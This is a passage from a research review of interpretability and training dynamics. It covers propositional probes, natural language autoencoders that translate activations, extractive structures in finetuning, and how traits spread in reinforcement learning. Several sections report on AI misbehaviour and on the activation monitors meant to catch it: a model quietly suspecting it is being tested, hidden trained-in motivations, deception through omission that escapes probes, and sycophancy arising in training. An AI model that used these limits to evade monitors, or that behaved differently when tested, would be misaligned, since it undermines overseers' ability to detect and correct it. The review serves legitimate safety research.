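Dai and colleagues used Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which also helps answer the objection that the probes paper rests on one older model, Tulu-2-13b. Feng and colleagues had repeated their tests on Llama-2-13b-chat with mostly similar results, but Tulu-2-13b is a version of Llama 2. The binding structure is evidently not limited to that family. Dai and colleagues did not test whether it stays faithful in newer models when those models' answers are unfaithful.

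All these difficulties concern reading a text correctly, and in every test the overseer has the text too. To learn where Alice lives, the overseer could give the text to a second model that nobody has tampered with. The probes' results are valuable evidence about where unfaithful answers come from, but as a safeguard, reading activations is most useful for detecting things that are not in the input, such as a plan or a suspicion. A model that intends to deceive its user may represent the user's documents perfectly. Propositional probes would flag a false statement it made about those documents, but they would not detect the intention. They would also miss the deception if the model left things out or chose a harmful action instead of making a false statement.

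### Translating activations into text

Several research groups now try to read what a model represents by training a language model to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer questions about another model's activations, which are inserted into their input in place of ordinary words. Anthropic's version, from May 2026, does not use questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation into a passage of English and another copy to turn the passage back into an activation. The pair scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

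The results concern a model's suspicions and motivations, which propositional probes cannot detect. In a test of whether Claude, Anthropic's model, takes destructive actions while coding, the passages suggested in 16% of cases that it suspected a test, though it never wrote this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use. In another experiment, an automated investigator had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the passages and less than 3% without them.

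The method's output can also contain made-up details. Anthropic gives an example of a passage that quoted words absent from the text. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. The method also generates hundreds of words for each activation, which is too many for large-scale monitoring.

Critics go further and question whether a good reconstruction is any evidence that a description is accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions of this kind picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. A description can be distinctive enough to identify an activation without describing it correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this point to a model's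 suspicions of being tested. The checks that Anthropic's researchers ran would have given the same results if an activation encoded only the artificial style of a prompt or the format of a benchmark. Levinstein and Herrmann's worry applies here too, and it is harder to answer than for propositional probes because nobody has a list of the model's actual suspicions to compare the descriptions with.

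Anthropic has nevertheless used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, in line with a wider change in its research. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking their mechanisms into parts. The team now prioritizes safety work that can have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so overseers learn less from what it writes. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind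 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system whose first layer is probes on activations, followed by AI reviewers and investigators and then by people.

The companies have thus come closer to the aim that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt stated in 2024, but by a different method. The three Berkeley researchers started from a mechanism they could explain, built a reader on top of it, and expected the reader to improve as people discovered more about how models represent meaning. A translator trained on activations doesn't depend on such discoveries, but its users know less about why it works and when it will fail. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute says of monitoring techniques in general that many are new and that their efficacy and limits are "poorly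 understood".

One recent result suggests that readable tools still need something like a binding score. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe Anthropic's J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts are present in a model's middle layers. It links each word in the vocabulary to a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that a model planning to deceive its user and a user planning to deceive the model involve the same concepts. On three recent open models, simple probes could identify who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full activations, but they did worse on the part that the J-lens makes readable than on a random part of the same size. A monitor that relied on the lens could therefore detect a plan to deceive but miss whether it was the model's or the user's.

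## The aim of explaining what a model learns from its training data

Probes and translators read a model while it processes a particular text. An overseer who wants to know what the model will do with other texts needs an account of what training has stored in its weights, which is the subject of the finetuning paper. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt want this account to be detailed enough to cover single sentences in the training data, and they hope for a theory of generalization in which the order of that data matters.

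Feng and coauthors study out-of-context reasoning, as when a model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" completes "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". Such reasoning might matter for safety because a model trained on texts that describe how a company tests its models could use that description during a test, even though the prompt doesn't mention it. A developer who only checks whether the model can repeat its training texts would not anticipate this.

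### How a stored fact reaches an answer

To answer "Japanese", the model has to process the name, recall Tokyo, and then recall the language spoken there. Finetuning supplied only the link between John Doe and Tokyo. Feng and colleagues call the parts of the model that carry out these steps **extractive structures**. These parts are attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLPs, which transform the vector at each token separately.

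The *informative* components are the ones whose changed weights store the new fact. *Upstream* components process the name and supply the input that makes the informative ones produce Tokyo, and *downstream* components turn Tokyo into Japanese. Each role has its own score. Let R, the reward, be the log probability of the first token of the right answer. If W<sub>C</sub> stands for the original weights of a component C and W′<sub>C</sub> for its finetuned weights, the informative score is

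I<sub>C</sub> = R[W<sub>C</sub> ← W′<sub>C</sub>] − R,

which is the gain in reward when C alone receives its finetuned weights and the rest of the model keeps the original ones.

For the downstream score, C keeps its original weights but receives the input it would get in the finetuned model. If "Japanese" becomes more probable, C must be using something that earlier finetuned components recalled. The upstream score measures how much more C's output matters once the later layers have their finetuned weights, because a query has little effect until there is a stored fact for it to retrieve. The researchers estimated all these scores from gradients, which takes much less computation than swapping every component in turn.

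"John Doe lives in Tokyo" supplies the first step of the inference, and the model already knows the second. In another dataset, the new fact supplies the second step. The model learns that the mayor of London is John Doe, and is then asked to name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge. Each dataset has 20 made-up facts. In OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, the informative scores for first-step facts were highest in the early and middle MLPs, at the tokens of the name. For second-step facts, they were highest in late layers, at the last token of the prompt. This makes sense because the layers run in order, and the model has to work out that the city is London before it can find the mayor.

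Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing some layers and finetuning only the others. The table shows the mean rank of the right answer when the model had to complete an implication. A rank of 0 means the right answer came first, and guessing among 20 candidates gives a mean rank of 9.5.

| Frozen layers | Implications of first-step facts | Implications of second-step facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
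| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly with either group frozen, with a mean rank of 0. The two versions differed only in how they could use the facts, which a test of recall would not have shown. Feng and colleagues conclude that people who edit facts in a model's weights should change every layer, so that the model can use an edited fact in either step.

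The experiment shows where a model can store a fact, which may differ from where it normally stores one. In a variant, the researchers finetuned all the layers and then reset some of them. Resetting the first 24 raised the mean rank of the first-step facts themselves from 0 to 5.10, while resetting the last 8 left it at 0. Ordinary finetuning therefore spreads a fact over many layers but puts more of it in the early and middle ones.

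In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion by a different method. They finetuned a model on facts about which actors had appeared together in invented films, then ran it with the finetuned weights at some tokens of a sentence and the original weights at the others. Using the finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the finetuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. The researchers call the process at the name "enrichment" and the one at the last token "recall". In some cases, either was enough on its own.

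Nief and colleagues also finetuned a Gemma model on Wikipedia articles about 20 real films released after the model. The same two places mattered, though each had less effect by itself than with invented films. This is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on artificial sentences. Recall at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT2-XL and Pythia, so models evidently differ in how they retrieve what they learned from finetuning. Together with the freezing experiment, this suggests that a fact available only through late recall would be of little use as the first step of an inference. Nief and colleagues tested only recall of the facts themselves, and they suggest trying questions with several steps next.

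### Learning to use stored facts

Finetuning on John Doe's sentence doesn't train the model to answer questions about language, yet the downstream components can use the result to answer them. Feng and colleagues suggest that models acquire this ability in pretraining, when the data contains an implication of a fact the model has already stored. The model can then memorize the implication separately or learn to derive it from the stored fact. Learning to derive it makes the model better at using facts in the form in which training stores them.

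If so, a model that sees every implication before the corresponding fact should not acquire the ability, because it has no fact to derive the implication from. To test this, the researchers paired 20 cities with 20 animals at random and invented two relations, so that the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained three copies of OLMo-7b on facts and implications about 80 people, showing each copy every text eight times. One copy saw the facts first, one saw the implications first, and one saw them shuffled together. The researchers then finetuned each copy on only the facts about 20 new people and tested whether it could name the animal implied for each person.

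All three copies learned the same training texts, but the copy that had seen the implications first was much worse than the other two at working out the new people's animals. The copies had therefore learned different things from the same data. Feng and colleagues present this as a departure from the usual statistical view, in which training selects a well-fitting model from a family of possible ones and the path to that model has no special importance. Ordinary pretraining mixes facts and implications much as the shuffled condition did, and that condition worked well. Order is therefore more likely to matter in practice between stages of training, for instance when a developer adds new material after pretraining.

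The hypothesis also implies that the ability should be located in a particular change of weights. When the facts come first, the model learns them in the first half of training and learns to derive animals from cities in the second half. Subtracting the weights at the halfway point from the final weights should isolate the ability, and it should then be possible to graft the difference onto another model:

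W<sub>graft</sub> = W<sub>F′</sub> + (W<sub>F, Impl F</sub> − W<sub>F</sub>).

Here F is the original set of facts, Impl F is the set of their implications, and F′ is a counterfactual set in which the same people are paired with different cities. Suppose Grace is paired with Tokyo in F and Paris in F′, and the animal for Tokyo is the tiger and the animal for Paris is the penguin. The grafted model should answer "penguin" if the difference in weights contains the ability to get from city to animal, and "tiger" if it contains only memorized answers.

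On the counterfactual implications, the mean rank of the right answer was 9.13 before the graft and 1.13 after. As a control, the researchers grafted the weight change from a model that had learned the implications without learning the facts, which gave a mean rank of 8.38. The main graft also improved the rank of the original answers, such as "tiger" for Grace, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the model had partly memorized them as well.

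This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but it is strongest in one model at one learning rate (the size of the adjustments in training). An appendix gives results for four models at four learning rates and four lengths of training, averaged over five runs. The next table shows, for each model, the setting at which the graft worked best on the counterfactual implications.

| Model | Counterfactual answers, control | Counterfactual answers, graft | Original answers, graft |
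|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 8.9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3-8b | 9.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 9.3 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2-7b | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

The graft beat the control in every model. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, however, the memorized answers ranked above the derived ones at all 16 settings. Even in OLMo-7b, the highest learning rate with the shortest training left the counterfactual answers at 8.5, close to guessing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are weaker and more sensitive to these settings outside OLMo, and conclude that the other models memorize more.

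They also report a result that does not fit their explanation. The copy of OLMo-7b that saw the implications first still generalized a little, and for the other models the order made hardly any difference at some settings. They infer that some other, unknown mechanism is at work. It is also unclear which components carry the grafted ability. The components that the graft changed in useful ways should be the ones with high downstream scores, but the two measures correlated only weakly (r² was 0.10 for MLPs and 0.07 for attention heads). These findings all concern two-step inferences about invented people, in sentences built from fixed templates.

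### Predicting which facts a model will build on

A theory of generalization should predict what a model will do with its training data. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) takes a step toward this by distinguishing between "active" facts, which a model generalizes from, and "inert" facts, which it can only recall. For example, a model that has learned to pair Paris with a crab may or may not give the same answer for Munich, another European city. Whether a fact was linearly readable before finetuning predicted such generalization better than whether the model could recall it. Simple probes rely on linear readability, so these monitoring tools may also help predict the effects of training.

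There are also mathematical results for much simpler networks. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that finetuning can make facts from pretraining accessible without repeating each one, as long as it covers enough of the ways in which the pretraining texts expressed them. The error then becomes exponentially small, whereas with too little coverage the model can answer wrongly even though the facts remain in its weights. These are roughly the kind of bounds that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt hoped for in their early draft. But they concern recalling facts rather than drawing inferences from them, and a one-layer network lacks the distinction between early and late layers that mattered in OLMo-7b.

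### From facts to values and behavior

In the John Doe example, the researchers know what correct generalization looks like, because the city, Tokyo, determines the language. Examples of good behavior don't determine which disposition a model learns. A model rewarded for correct answers may learn to work them out, to agree with users who are usually right, or to seek whatever earns a reward. To make training safer, a theory would have to predict which of these tendencies develops and how strongly, whether it survives later training, and how it makes the model behave in situations the training did not cover.

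Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how the wrong tendency can spread. They trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the user. When at least half the hints in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

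To describe this, they use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can score from a model's output, the average level T changes in one training step by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the output's score for the trait and ω is its new probability divided by its old one. In other words, a trait spreads when the outputs that show it gain more probability than the rest. Estimates from this equation closely tracked the measured rise in sycophancy. However, ω requires the model's probabilities after the step as well as before it, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened and does not forecast it.

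The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behavior will develop in reinforcement learning from how common it is beforehand and how much the reward favors it. In a related formula, reward rises in proportion to how much the rewards vary across a model's attempts at the same prompt. With one constant fitted on a single run, this formula predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. The correlation is impressive, but these gains are in things the training aims at. Sycophancy in the arithmetic experiment was a side effect, and someone would have had to think of measuring it.

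Other researchers are working on the same problem with simplified models. The research group Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, including cases where "the rich get richer". Feng and colleagues likewise think that what a model learns depends on what it has already learned. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reasoning about the reward itself more likely to become dominant, even if such reasoning is rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They write that discussion of this question currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

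The theory of extractive structures does not explain why one learned preference lasts through further training much better than another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models whose training had given them a preference for cheese and a preference for America. After further reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, with no reward for dropping either preference, the cheese preference was at 90.0% to 99.7% and the American one at 18.8% to 89.0%. Giving models reasons for their rules seems to have helped the American preference last. After ordinary training on coding, it was at 77.0% in models whose rules had been grounded in values and 59.5% in models that had simply been assigned their rules.

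Apart from an experiment in which Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features, these studies mostly count how often each behavior occurs in a model's outputs. A useful theory of generalization may need little interpretability, but counting covers only behaviors that someone has thought to measure, in situations that someone has tried. It also doesn't explain why rewarding correct answers to some questions makes a model follow wrong hints on others, which depends on how weight changes from training on some inputs affect the model's outputs on others.

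Feng and colleagues study how models learn facts from training data, but their informative score could in principle be applied to behavior too, because it only needs a measurable R. If R were the log probability of following a wrong hint, rather than of "Japanese", the score would identify the components whose changes made the model sycophantic. The rest of the framework may be harder to transfer. Tokyo is a known intermediate answer between John Doe and "Japanese", and one component stores it while another uses it. A tendency to agree with users may have no such intermediate step, which would make it unclear what the upstream and downstream components pass to each other.
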